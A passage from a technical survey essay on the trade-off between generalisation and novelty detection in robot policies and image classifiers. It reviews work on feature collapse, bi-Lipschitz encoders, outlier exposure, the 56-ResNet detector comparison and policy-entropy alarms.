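Averaging readings over time can improve detection in the second row but not in the last. The average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the noise of a single reading, which restores the AUROC to 0.98. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses the same effect to argue that longer samples make machine-written text easier to detect. Successive camera images are far from independent, so a robot would need many more than 100. If t is zero for the whole sequence of representations, more readings don't help.

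### When an undetectable change is harmless

If the chance of failure depends only on the representation, the failure rate can be higher in novel situations than in familiar ones by at most the distance t. With t = 0.05, a robot that fails in 2% of familiar situations fails in at most 7% of novel ones. Under the same condition, a change that no detector could find (t = 0) would not raise the failure rate.

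The red tape case violates the condition because whether the floor gives way depends on the panel, and the representation no longer distinguishes weak panels from strong ones. So t can be zero even when the failure rate rises sharply.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) turns this link between detection and generalisation into a training method. It feeds the encoder's representations to a shift detector in the order the data were collected, and penalises the encoder when the detector reacts. The detector works like a gambler who bets that the data are changing. If they aren't, an alarm set to go off at 100 times the starting capital has at most a 1% chance of ever going off.

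The main test used a simulated robot arm that learned from 300 demonstrations to put a red block into a bowl. The colours of the table and bowl changed slightly after 100 demonstrations and again after 200. The detector reacted soon after the first change when given the raw images or the representations of an ordinarily trained network, but it never reacted when given the representations from the new method. When the table then became much greener than it had been in training, the new policy kept working and the ordinary one got significantly worse.

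This directly demonstrates the suspected mechanism, since the method improves generalisation by stopping a detector from responding. The evidence is narrow, however, because the arm imitated demonstrations rather than learning from reward (Majumdar mentions reinforcement learning only as a possible extension), the colour change was harmless, and the published detector readings come from the training sequence. The detector on raw images also still worked.

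A detector that misses one change may still catch others. The training colours varied only in blue and green, and Majumdar points out that the representation could remain sensitive to red, in which case the policy might fail on a redder table. That sensitivity would help a detector notice the change. Majumdar also notes that a representation might defeat the detector used in training but not a different one.

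Majumdar's theoretical argument has a condition much like the one above. It starts with a detector that uses the robot's record of successes and failures. If even an efficient detector of this kind would be slow to find a change, the failure rate can't have changed much. To extend the result to representations, he assumes that a detector using them finds every change at least as quickly as the one using failures. This assumption fails in the red tape example, where a detector on the representations would never react but one that counted broken panels eventually would.

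### Feature collapse

The lamp that leaves no trace in the representation is an example of *feature collapse*. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes this as mapping out-of-distribution inputs to the same regions of the representation as familiar inputs. Bisimulation does this by design, as in the balloon example.

The usual protection is to make the encoder f preserve distances between inputs, up to constant factors:

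K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here d measures how different two inputs are, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. A function that satisfies both inequalities is *bi-Lipschitz*. The lower bound provides sensitivity by preventing different inputs from sharing a representation. The upper bound provides smoothness, which helps a network generalise, by limiting how far a small change in the input can move the representation. The upper bound alone doesn't prevent collapse, since an encoder that maps every input to zero satisfies it. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026), for example, acknowledges that its method strictly enforces only the upper bound, and only in the last layers of the network.

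Engineers approximate the two-sided condition with two ingredients. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes h(x) = x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the weights so that g stretches no distance by more than a factor c. If c is below 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − c) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

If each layer preserves at least half of every distance (c = 0.5), ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only 0.5¹⁰ of it, about a thousandth. Different inputs then can't have the same representation, but the distances between them can still shrink enough to mislead a crude detector. The lower bound also can't hold for every possible image if the encoder compresses 21,168 pixel values into a few hundred numbers. At best, it holds for the much smaller set of images that a camera is likely to record.

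The lower bound is also incompatible with exact invariance. If red and grey tape share a representation, the distance between their representations is zero, but the distance between their images is not. Choosing a d that treats the two tapes as identical would satisfy the inequality, but the inequality would then no longer guarantee that a detector can tell them apart.

Mukhoti and colleagues combined the two ingredients with a simple detector that fits one bell curve to the representations of each class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether it could detect pictures of house numbers as novel. The AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary network scored by the spread of its class probabilities. When the novel pictures came from CIFAR-100, which contains a hundred other classes, the figures were 0.913 and 0.894. The two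 systems differed in both detector and encoder, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) varied the constraint. The constraint reduced collapse, mostly through the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of medical images. The constraint could also damage generalisation. After training on plain digits, a network that had to encode colour did worse on coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task let in spurious correlations.

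Pixel reconstruction may not offer the same protection. Charpentier and colleagues found that adding a reconstruction loss did not prevent collapse, even in toy examples. If a lamp is always off in training, reconstruction might not help because the decoder can redraw the unlit lamp even when the representation contains no information about it.

*Neural collapse* is a different effect, in which familiar images of each class bunch together around a single point late in training. This can help a detector, because novel images are more likely to land in the empty space between the bunches. It does not involve moving novel inputs onto familiar ones, which can only hurt detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of several networks and found that layers with tighter bunches were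 better for detection and worse for learning new categories.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

The bi-Lipschitz condition depends on the choice of distance, and no simple choice is right. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) works out the consequences for image classifiers that are meant to give the same answer when someone slightly alters the image.

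For a picture of a handwritten 3, ε* is the size of the smallest alteration that makes people see a different digit. Some larger alterations, such as moving the whole digit sideways, still leave a 3. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier to keep its answer under every alteration up to size ε. If ε is no larger than ε*, the classifier may still be too sensitive and misread the shifted 3. If ε is larger than ε*, the classifier is too invariant and still answers "3" when an alteration has turned the picture into, say, a 5. Avoiding both errors requires a distance that puts every picture with the same meaning closer to the original than any picture with a different meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because the distance could be used to classify any picture by its nearest neighbour.

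In the warehouse, repainting an aisle may be harmless even though it changes nearly every pixel. A strip of red tape changes very few pixels, but it marks a floor that can't support the robot's weight.

They tested this by altering an average of about 26 pixels in pictures of digits and asking 40 people to label the results. Where people saw a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 80% of the time. Five networks designed to withstand small alterations agreed only 27% to 58% of the time. Another network was mathematically proven to give the original label for at least 87% of the test pictures under any alteration up to a given size. On pictures that one of the researchers had altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

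Networks that also trained with data augmentation, on slightly rotated and shifted digits, agreed with people more often, though still less often than the ordinary network. So it matters whether the engineer picks changes that are actually irrelevant or just small in pixels.

These results concern a classifier's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues stress that their argument does not extend to the layers before the output, and they cite work that found the internal representations of robust networks harder to confuse than those of ordinary ones. As with SVEA's Q-values, a change in the input can alter the representation without altering the output.

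### The sensitive-robust theorem

The best-known formal result on the two abilities together concerns the opposite effect, a loss of generalisation from training for detection. It appears in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024), by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, a different group from the one behind DBC. The paper considers a classifier with K classes and two kinds of unfamiliar image. Some show a known class in an altered form, such as a car in snow, and the classifier should still label them correctly. Others show a new class, and the detector should flag them. The detector treats an image as novel when the classifier's largest class probability is low.

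Training for detection pushes the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes on novel images. The detection loss L_det is the cross-entropy between an even spread and the predicted probabilities. Its minimum is log K, which it reaches when the prediction is perfectly even. The theorem is

E_alt ≥ C − √2 · mean of √(L_det − log K) − 2d

E_alt is the cross-entropy error on the altered images, and the mean is over images of new classes. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier's training. The *disparity discrepancy* d compares how much two classifiers' predictions differ on the altered images with how much they differ on the new classes. It is the largest excess of the first difference over the second, across all pairs of classifiers that the network could represent.

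The proof has three steps.

1. A detection loss close to log K forces the predictions on new classes to be nearly even (Pinsker's inequality).
2. If d is small, the predictions on altered images must be nearly even as well.
3. A nearly even prediction gives the correct class little probability, so the cross-entropy can't be low.

For example, with ten classes and unambiguous labels, the proof gives a C of at most 0.8, and log K is 2.30. At a detection loss of 2.80, the middle term is 1.0, so the lower limit on the error is negative and the theorem rules nothing out. At a loss of 2.32, the middle term is 0.2 and the limit rises to 0.6 − 2d. If d = 0.1, the error on altered images is then at least 0.4.

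Even with perfect detection training, the theorem is vacuous for ten classes once d reaches 0.4. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption of a small d by arguing that new classes are so diverse that some will resemble altered pictures of known ones. That is reasonable for the hard cases. But d is the largest difference over all classifiers that the network could represent, and a large network can probably represent two that agree on zebras and disagree on cars in snow. For such a network, d may be close to 1. Training doesn't explore everything a network could represent, so the conflict could still arise in practice, but experiments would have to establish that.

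A classifier can also answer correctly with a high cross-entropy. If it gives the right class a probability of 20% and each of nine others about 9%, its top choice is correct, but its cross-entropy is 1.61. Similarly, an agent that always takes its highest-rated action could act well even if its ratings are nearly equal.

The inequality can be rearranged to give a minimum detection loss for a given error on altered images. If that error is 0.1 and d is 0.1, the detection loss must average at least about 2.43, so the predictions on new classes can't be perfectly even. They can still be quite flat, with about 31% for the likeliest class and the rest spread over the others. If the likeliest class gets 95% on familiar images, the detector separates familiar images from new ones without error. So the theorem rules out the perfectly even predictions that detection training aims for, but it doesn't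 rule out good detection. Zhang and colleagues add that it doesn't directly cover detectors with their own output branch. It also doesn't deal with actions or rewards.

### Ways out

Each of these results limits a detector that has to use a particular representation or output. An engineer can give the detector a different input, so none of the results forces an agent to choose between generalising and detecting novelty.

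A detector on the raw camera image keeps the highest t available from the camera, whatever training has done to the encoder, but it can still perform poorly. Suppose the lit lamp shifts 12 of the 21,168 numbers in a colour image by three standard deviations each, and the noise in each number is independent. A detector that used only those 12 numbers would be almost perfect. One that adds up the squared deviations over the whole image gets an AUROC of only about 0.64, because noise in the other numbers nearly hides the shift. It would also react to harmless changes in daylight. And if an agent corrects for a fault, even its raw observations may look ordinary.

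The encoder can produce two sets of numbers, one for the policy and one for the detector, with the invariance loss applied only to the policy's set. A detector that uses both sets can't have a lower t than one that uses the policy's set alone.

Harun and colleagues built a classifier along these lines. Its encoder keeps the representations of each class spread out, and a fixed block of layers after the encoder clusters them tightly for the detector. They trained it on 100 classes of photographs and tested it on eight other datasets, with a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. With the VGG17 architecture, an ordinary network wrongly accepted 95% of the novel images, while the divided network accepted 65%. The error in learning new categories from the encoder's representation fell from 50% to 42%. A small transformer improved less. It accepted 83% of novel images instead of 90%,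 and its error on new categories barely changed. Learning new categories isn't quite the generalisation that matters for a frozen policy, which has to cope with altered versions of familiar ones.

The extra block detects better than the encoder, even though its t can't be higher because the encoder supplies its entire input. This happens because the simple detector gets closer to the best achievable performance when the representation is tidy.

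Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the trained classifier unchanged and attach the detector to an earlier layer. They look for a layer where the classes are already easy to tell apart but differences within a class still make up more than a fifth of the total variation. Their detectors matched or beat methods that require retraining. This is an attractive option for an agent that is already deployed, provided that the invariance appears only in the network's later layers.

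The separation can also happen in the output. Zhang and colleagues propose a way around their theorem in which the classifier produces an amount of evidence for each class. Evidence of 80, 10 and 10 gives probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and so does evidence of 8, 1 and 1. The probabilities determine the answer, and the total, 100 or 10, can serve as the novelty signal. Training lowers the total on novel images while keeping the probabilities roughly the same.

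**Equivariance.** An invariant representation stays fixed when the input changes. An *equivariant* one changes in a known way:

f(T(o)) = M · f(o)

T is a change to the observation, such as a rotation, and M is the corresponding change to the representation. Invariance is the special case in which M changes nothing.

Suppose two numbers in the robot's representation define an arrow whose length is the clear distance ahead and whose angle is the tilt of the picture. In training, the tilt stays within a couple of degrees of zero. If a knock then twists the camera by 20 degrees, the arrow turns by 20 degrees but keeps its length. A policy that sets its speed by the length is unaffected, and it can use the angle to correct its steering. A detector can also use the angle, which is now about ten standard deviations from normal. An invariant representation would have stored only the length, so a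 detector using it could not have registered the twist.

SADA's agents did something similar with rotated pictures, without being built to. But an engineer can build in equivariance only to changes that they know beforehand and whose effects they can write down, such as rotations, shifts and mirror images. That excludes changes like a wet floor or a machine that nobody has seen before.

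## Experiments on image classifiers

Image classifiers provide the best-controlled evidence on how much detection ability a network loses in practice when it is trained to generalise. Researchers can download dozens of trained classifiers that share an architecture and a training set, attach different detectors without retraining, and test them all on the same novel pictures. Repeating this with RL agents would mean training every agent in a simulator, usually several times, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies.

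In most of these experiments, as in the sensitive-robust theorem, a picture is novel if it shows a new class of object, and a classifier copes with change if it still names a known class correctly when the picture is altered.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. All were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, but by different methods. None was tuned to detect novelty. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 novelty detectors on each version, using eight sets of novel images. Some sets contained photographs close to the ImageNet classes, others contained textures or handwritten digits, and one contained artificial images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor.

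The original training method gives an accuracy of 76.19% on familiar test photographs. Among networks less accurate than that, the more accurate ones tended to be better at detecting novel images, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated). Among the networks above 76.19%, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.082.

That coefficient shows how weakly accuracy predicts detection, but not how far detection fell. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists each network's average AUROC over all detectors and test sets. The baseline scored 0.891 and the 26 networks with higher accuracy averaged 0.849, a drop of about 0.04, or four more misordered pairs in every hundred. The coefficient evidently pools every detector's results on every test set, and these results vary widely for reasons unrelated to training. Averaging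 each network's scores first gives a rank correlation of about −0.54 across the same 26 networks.

The decline is also very uneven.

| Training method | Networks | Accuracy on familiar images | Mean AUROC | Range of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method (baseline) | 1 | 76.2% | 0.891 | – |
| Data augmentation | 22 | 60.2–78.6% | 0.874 | 0.797–0.897 |
| Contrastive and similar pretraining | 7 | 69.0–77.4% | 0.848 | 0.790–0.880 |
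| Adversarial training | 15 | 54.6–75.9% | 0.844 | 0.706–0.889 |
| Newer combined recipes | 10 | 77.5–80.9% | 0.817 | 0.743–0.867 |
| Frozen random filters | 1 | 74.9% | 0.798 | – |

Most augmentation did little harm to detection. Seventeen of the 22 networks trained with it scored within 0.02 of the baseline, and AugMix had the highest score of all 56 networks, at 0.897. AugMix blends several altered versions of a picture and penalises the network for classifying the original and the altered copies differently. Its score suggests that training a network to ignore alterations does not always weaken detection. But the novel images mostly showed new kinds of object, which AugMix gives a network no reason to ignore. The result might have been different if the novelty had been strange colours or lighting.

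Two of the augmentations that did worst were MixUp, at 0.841, and CutMix, at 0.797. MixUp blends two training pictures and also blends their labels:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.6, MixUp labels a blend of a dog and a chair "60% dog, 40% chair". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another and divides the label by area. The random overlay used in RL also blends two images, but it keeps the target the same whatever the added photograph shows. Because MixUp changes the target, the network has to recognise the added content, so the poor novelty detection of networks trained with MixUp is weak evidence about invariance.

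**Adversarial training** alters each training picture in the way most likely to fool the network, with the size of the change capped at ε, and trains the network to still give the original label. This is invariance training in a strict sense, and ε sets its strength. In one series, ε = 0.05 left the AUROC at 0.89, ε = 1 gave 0.86 and ε = 5 gave 0.74. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76% to 56% over the same series.

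Most of the less accurate networks were trained adversarially, so they account for most of the rise in detection with accuracy. This means that detection fell as training demanded more invariance, which is the closest result in the study to the suspected trade-off. But these networks also got worse at recognising familiar objects, so they may have failed to detect novelty simply because they had learned less about the pictures.

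**Contrastive training.** All seven networks in this group had a lower AUROC than the baseline, and six were also less accurate. The exception was SupCon, which trains a network to represent pictures of the same class similarly. It was more accurate than the baseline, at 77.4%, but had the lowest AUROC of the seven, 0.790. Training MoCo v3 for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100 raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 74.6% and its AUROC from 0.841 to 0.856.

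**Combined recipes.** The largest losses among accurate networks came from ten recent recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy, all of which scored below the baseline. The most accurate of the 56 networks, trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe, reached 80.9% accuracy but had the second-lowest AUROC, 0.743. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors on this network missed 63% of novel images on average, compared with 42% for the baseline. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) reported the same drop in newer networks from the torchvision software library and reduced it by changing the augmentations that caused it.

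These figures come from one trained network per training method, so a difference of 0.01 could be chance. Accuracy on familiar photographs is also only a proxy for handling unfamiliar ones. Several augmentations in the study, including AugMix and PRIME, are designed mainly to help networks classify corrupted pictures, and they reduced detection performance little or not at all. Training recipes aimed at accuracy on ordinary photographs reduced it much more.

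### Compressed features and mismatched detectors

To find out why the accurate networks did worse, Krumpl and colleagues compared the representations just before the output layer in four of the networks. The representations became more compressed from the baseline through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2, spreading over a smaller volume and using fewer independent directions. The share of values close to zero was more than a hundred times higher in the TorchVision 2 network than in the baseline.

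Compression hurt the detectors that depend on the size of particular numbers. One simple detector uses the largest *logit*, the network's raw score for a class before it is converted to a probability. ReAct, a more elaborate detector, relies on a pattern in ordinarily trained networks, where familiar images produce steady activations and novel images produce lower but more erratic ones. It caps the highest activations before computing its score. The percentages below are the share of novel images from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, that each detector missed.

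| Network | Missed by largest logit | Missed by ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31% | 17% |
| MixUp | 58% | 40% |
| CutMix | 71% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 78% | 89% |

ReAct was the better detector on the baseline but the worse one on TorchVision 2. The detection performance of SCALE, which rescales activations inside the network, also fell sharply as the networks' accuracy rose, but SCALE still had the best average rank of the 21 detectors across all 56 networks.

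Other detectors declined little or not at all. GRAM, which compares statistics of the features at many depths in the network, averaged only 0.017 below its baseline score. GEN and KLM both use the class probabilities. GEN declined very little and KLM did not decline, but KLM was among the weaker detectors, so its score had less room to fall.

KNN measures the distance from an image's representation to its nearest neighbours among the training images. It takes that representation from the same late layer as ReAct, so feature collapse would have made both methods fail. KNN remained comparatively stable, which means the compressed representations still contained much of the difference between familiar and novel images, but ReAct could no longer use it.

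An analysis of variance supports this reading. Training method alone explained about 10% of the variation in AUROC and choice of detector 7%, while the interaction between them explained 21%. An engineer who retrains a network therefore has good reason to retest the detector, and perhaps replace it, before concluding that the network can no longer distinguish novel inputs.

Krumpl and colleagues also asked whether detectors find novelty or just images that the network misclassifies. The oldest method, which treats a low maximum class probability as a sign of novelty, separated novel images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.907. Its AUROC fell to 0.677 when the familiar images were misclassified, because the network has low confidence in both kinds. GRAM scored 0.897 in both comparisons, but it was at chance (0.500) at separating the network's mistakes from its correct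 answers, where the probability method scored 0.848. GRAM would therefore suit an engineer who wants a record of everything new, while the probability method would be better for warning of likely errors, at least on familiar classes.

A smaller check on four vision transformers, a newer type of network, gave similar results. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting novelty, and distance-based detectors again held up best.

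### Training that improved both

Older experiments show that a well-chosen auxiliary objective can improve detection as well as generalisation. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotated each training picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained classifiers to predict the rotation as well as the class. The extra task made the classifiers more robust to corrupted pictures, deliberate tampering and wrong training labels, and better at detecting novel images.

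The result is less surprising given that a network must retain information about orientation to predict the rotation. The auxiliary loss therefore encourages it to keep information that class labels alone might not require. Rotation prediction is close to the opposite of invariance training, although both are called self-supervision.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) introduced *CSI*, a contrastive learning method. Like CURL, CSI trains a network to represent mildly altered copies of a picture, such as crops, in similar ways. But it treats strongly altered copies, especially rotated ones, as different pictures and pushes their representations apart. Novelty detection improved when training treated rotations as different and got worse when training treated them as the same. Both cases used rotation and differed only in how training treated it, so CSI is one of the clearest demonstrations that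 learned invariance can weaken detection.

Both methods are old, and later systems start from much larger pretrained networks, but the mechanism is still relevant. It is also consistent with the results of the contrastive networks in the ResNet comparison, which all fell below the baseline, though those networks differed from the baseline in other ways too.

Invariance can still help a detector if it removes differences that the detector should ignore. Smeu and colleagues, for example, want a car to drive past unfamiliar houses without raising an alarm. Their method, Stylist, starts with features from a pretrained network and training pictures in several styles. For each feature, it compares the distribution of values between every pair of styles. It then drops the features whose distributions change most and gives the detector the rest.

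In one test by Smeu and colleagues, objects appeared against unfamiliar landscapes, and the detector had to flag new kinds of object without reacting to the scenery. Dropping 70% of the features raised the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector from 0.798 to 0.851. The largest gain in their main comparison was 0.08, on satellite photographs, but this only raised a detector's AUROC from 0.419 to 0.499, which is about chance. With features from CLIP, a stronger pretrained network, the gain in the landscape test shrank to 0.004. They also report the best result across different numbers of dropped features, but someone without labelled novelties could not know in advance which number to choose.

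Stylist makes a detector better at flagging new objects by making it less sensitive to new landscapes. This is an improvement only if the detector doesn't need to flag new landscapes.

### How far learned invariance extends

A network that has learned to ignore rotation in familiar pictures may or may not ignore it in strange ones. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, measured this directly. They turned each picture to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and computed how much the representation moved:

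E = (1/M) × average of ‖φ(g · o) − φ̄(o)‖

Here g · o is the turned picture, φ̄(o) is the mean representation over the eight angles and M is the typical distance between the representations of different pictures. E is 0 if the network is perfectly invariant. If turned copies lie 0.5 from their mean on average and different pictures lie 5 apart, E is 0.1. If E were not divided by M, scaling down all of a network's representations would make it appear more invariant.

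The experiments compared three kinds of network, with ten networks of each kind. The first kind learned from randomly rotated handwritten digits, the second had rotation built into its layers, and the third had no training. All the trained networks classified more than 98% of rotated test digits correctly.

The augmented networks' invariance carried over to unfamiliar pictures. Their representations of these pictures were far more invariant than those of the untrained networks, and nearly as invariant as those of the networks with built-in rotation. Kvinge and colleagues describe the effect as mild, and it was clearest for pictures that differed from the training set only by common corruptions.

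They warn that a network that seems invariant on pictures from a completely different domain may merely be insensitive to them. When a picture was rotated, the untrained networks' representations changed a great deal, but their class probabilities changed less than those of either kind of trained network, because an untrained network gives much the same output for every picture. A steady output on an unfamiliar picture is therefore poor evidence that training taught the network to ignore the change.

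If colour behaves like rotation, a robot trained on recoloured aisles would partly ignore colour in a building unlike any it had seen, including the colour of some novel hazards. But because networks only partly ignore such changes in unfamiliar inputs, the changes could help detect novelty. If a network keeps its answer when a familiar picture is rotated but changes it when a novel one is, the changed answer is a sign of novelty. Kvinge and colleagues cite a method by Kaur and colleagues (2022) that detects unfamiliar inputs this way.

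### Training for both goals

Some of the strongest evidence of conflict comes from classifiers that generalise worse after being trained to detect novel inputs. A common method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class when shown extra pictures that belong to none of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) applied it to a ResNet-18 and found that the network detected most new classes better but was much less accurate on altered pictures of known ones.

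Zhang and colleagues, whose sensitive-robust theorem predicts a conflict between generalising and detecting novelty, measured this conflict for several methods. They added random noise to test pictures of known classes and recorded the classification accuracy. They also recorded how many pictures of new classes each detector missed when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy under noise | CIFAR-10: novelty missed | CIFAR-100: accuracy under noise | CIFAR-100: novelty missed | ImageNet-200: accuracy under noise | ImageNet-200: novelty missed |
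|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training for detection | 87.4% | 42.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6% | 6.6% | 45.5% | 22.3% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| SCONE | 78.8% | 7.0% | 56.7% | 47.6% | 74.9% | 52.5% |
| DUL | 88.0% | 5.9% | 56.3% | 12.5% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure cut the share of novel pictures that the classifier missed from 42% to under 7%, but it lowered accuracy under noise by almost 15 points. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, from 96.1% to 96.0%, so testing only on clean pictures would not have revealed the drop. The size of the drop depended on which extra pictures were used in training. With a different collection, TIN-597, it was about 7 points.

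On ImageNet-200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, outlier exposure barely reduced accuracy under noise, but it also improved detection only a little. The conflict is therefore much smaller on this harder dataset than on the two CIFAR sets of small pictures, so the CIFAR figures may not be typical.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how strongly training emphasised detection, in CIFAR-10 runs that started from a lower error than those in the table. With no emphasis, the network misclassified 9.6% of noisy pictures and the detector missed 35% of novel ones. The lightest emphasis cut the misses to 8.4% and raised the error to 13.6%. An emphasis a thousand times stronger cut the misses only to 5.6% and raised the error to 18.5%. For a second method, which trains the network to give new classes a distinctive *energy* (a score computed from all the logits together), the lightest emphasis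 cut the misses from 20.6% to 14.7% without reducing accuracy. The strongest cut them to 6.1%, but the error reached 24.4%. Much of the achievable improvement in detection therefore came with little or no increase in error, while the last few points came with a large one.

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCONE, an early attempt to pursue both goals. SCONE learns from unlabelled "wild" pictures of the kind a deployed classifier meets, which mix familiar scenes, altered versions of known classes and new classes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it improved on the untrained detector in both respects on CIFAR-100, but lost almost 9 points of accuracy under noise on CIFAR-10. These tests may understate what SCONE can do, because Zhang and colleagues list only pictures of new classes as the extra training data, and SCONE was designed for a mixture that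 also includes altered pictures of known classes.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DUL (decoupled uncertainty learning), is their way around the theorem, with the total evidence as the novelty signal. It starts from a finished classifier and fine-tunes it with three terms:

L = L_class + λ · ‖max(0, h₀ + m − h)‖ + γ · KL(p ‖ p₀)

L_class is the ordinary classification loss on familiar pictures. The other two terms apply to the extra pictures from new classes. Here h measures how uncertain the network is about the class probabilities themselves, and h₀ is its value before fine-tuning. The second term penalises the network until h has risen by a margin m. The third penalises any difference between the new class probabilities p and the old ones p₀. The weights λ and γ set the balance between the three terms.

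DUL missed 5.9% of novel pictures on CIFAR-10 and kept its accuracy under noise at 88.0%, slightly above the starting point. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy under noise varied by about 3 points between runs, so we can conclude only that it did no harm there. DUL still needs novel pictures for training, which someone has to collect without knowing which kinds of novelty will matter.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the third term on its own. When they added it to the energy method, accuracy under noise on CIFAR-10 recovered from 79.0% to 87.5%, and misses rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. Adding it to outlier exposure restored accuracy just as well, but misses rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. Outlier exposure signals novelty by flattening the class probabilities, so a term that holds them fixed removes most of its signal. An energy detector can also use a quantity other than those probabilities. This fits the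 theorem, which applies to detectors that use the class probabilities to identify novelty.

A recent successor, *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (Sekeh and Zhang, 2026), deals with classifiers that keep learning after deployment. It adds a correction to each training step. A value function, of the kind a critic learns in RL, estimates how many novel inputs the detector will miss in future, and the correction pushes the network towards missing fewer. The method borrows this technique from RL but does not train an agent.

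They prove that, under certain assumptions, the correction reduces both missed novelties and errors on altered pictures. The proof relies heavily on one assumption, which they call "gradient conflict" and describe as a tension between the two goals. As written, however, the inequality means that the goals agree, since a small step that raises the energy of new classes, and so makes them easier to detect, also tends to lower the error on altered pictures. The theorem shows how to exploit this agreement where it exists, and the CIFAR experiments raise the question of whether it exists in a large network.

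All these methods also assume that a classifier should correctly label every altered picture of a known class. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disputes this, arguing that an artefact can make a picture impossible to classify even though the list of classes has not changed, and that the classifier should then raise an alarm. If so, some of the accuracy that detection training loses on badly degraded pictures may not be worth keeping.

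### From pictures to agents

A classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture, whereas an agent's mistakes can take it to places it never reached in training. The novelty may grow with each mistake, so a detector that misses the first strange frame could still catch the tenth, though perhaps too late to prevent damage. A detector's miss rate on single pictures is therefore not a measure of how often its alarm would come too late during a run.

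Fixed labels also make the classifier experiments simpler. A dog in the snow is still a dog, so researchers know that the network's answer should stay the same when they alter the image. For a robot, snow on a loading ramp may change the right action even if every object in view has the same label as before.

Detectors that use class probabilities have no exact counterpart in an agent. A robot that can pass a pillar equally well on either side may give each turn a probability of 50%, even in a situation it has met thousands of times. A detector that treats flat probabilities as a sign of novelty would raise a false alarm there.

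Training methods are also harder to compare in a controlled way in reinforcement learning. The 56 ResNets all learned from the same photographs, so what counted as familiar stayed the same whatever the training method. An agent collects its own training data by acting. If augmentation makes it a better driver, it will visit different parts of the warehouse during training, which changes both its representation and the set of situations that are familiar to it.

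## Experiments on RL agents: alarms that read the policy

A policy network that chooses among a fixed set of actions computes a logit for each one and converts the logits into probabilities. The alarm that needs the least extra computation uses those probabilities, because the agent already computes them at every step. Training is expected to make the policy strongly favour one action in situations the agent has met often, so nearly equal probabilities may be a sign of novelty. The pillar that a robot can pass on either side is an exception, because the probabilities may be nearly equal even when the pillar is familiar. Experiments are needed to show how much such exceptions matter.

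The usual score is the *entropy* of the policy:

H = −Σ π(a | o) log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability of action a given the observation o, and the sum runs over all actions. With four actions, H is 1.39 if all are equally likely, and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

Entropy does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities and their entropy unchanged, but it raises the *energy score*, φ = log Σ exp(fₐ), by 10, where fₐ is the logit of action a. Other alarms use features from the layers before the logits, which may contain differences that never affect the choice of action.

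### New levels of a familiar game

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, tested the entropy alarm in CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent must run and jump from the left of a level past pits, obstacles and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that learns a policy and a critic together.

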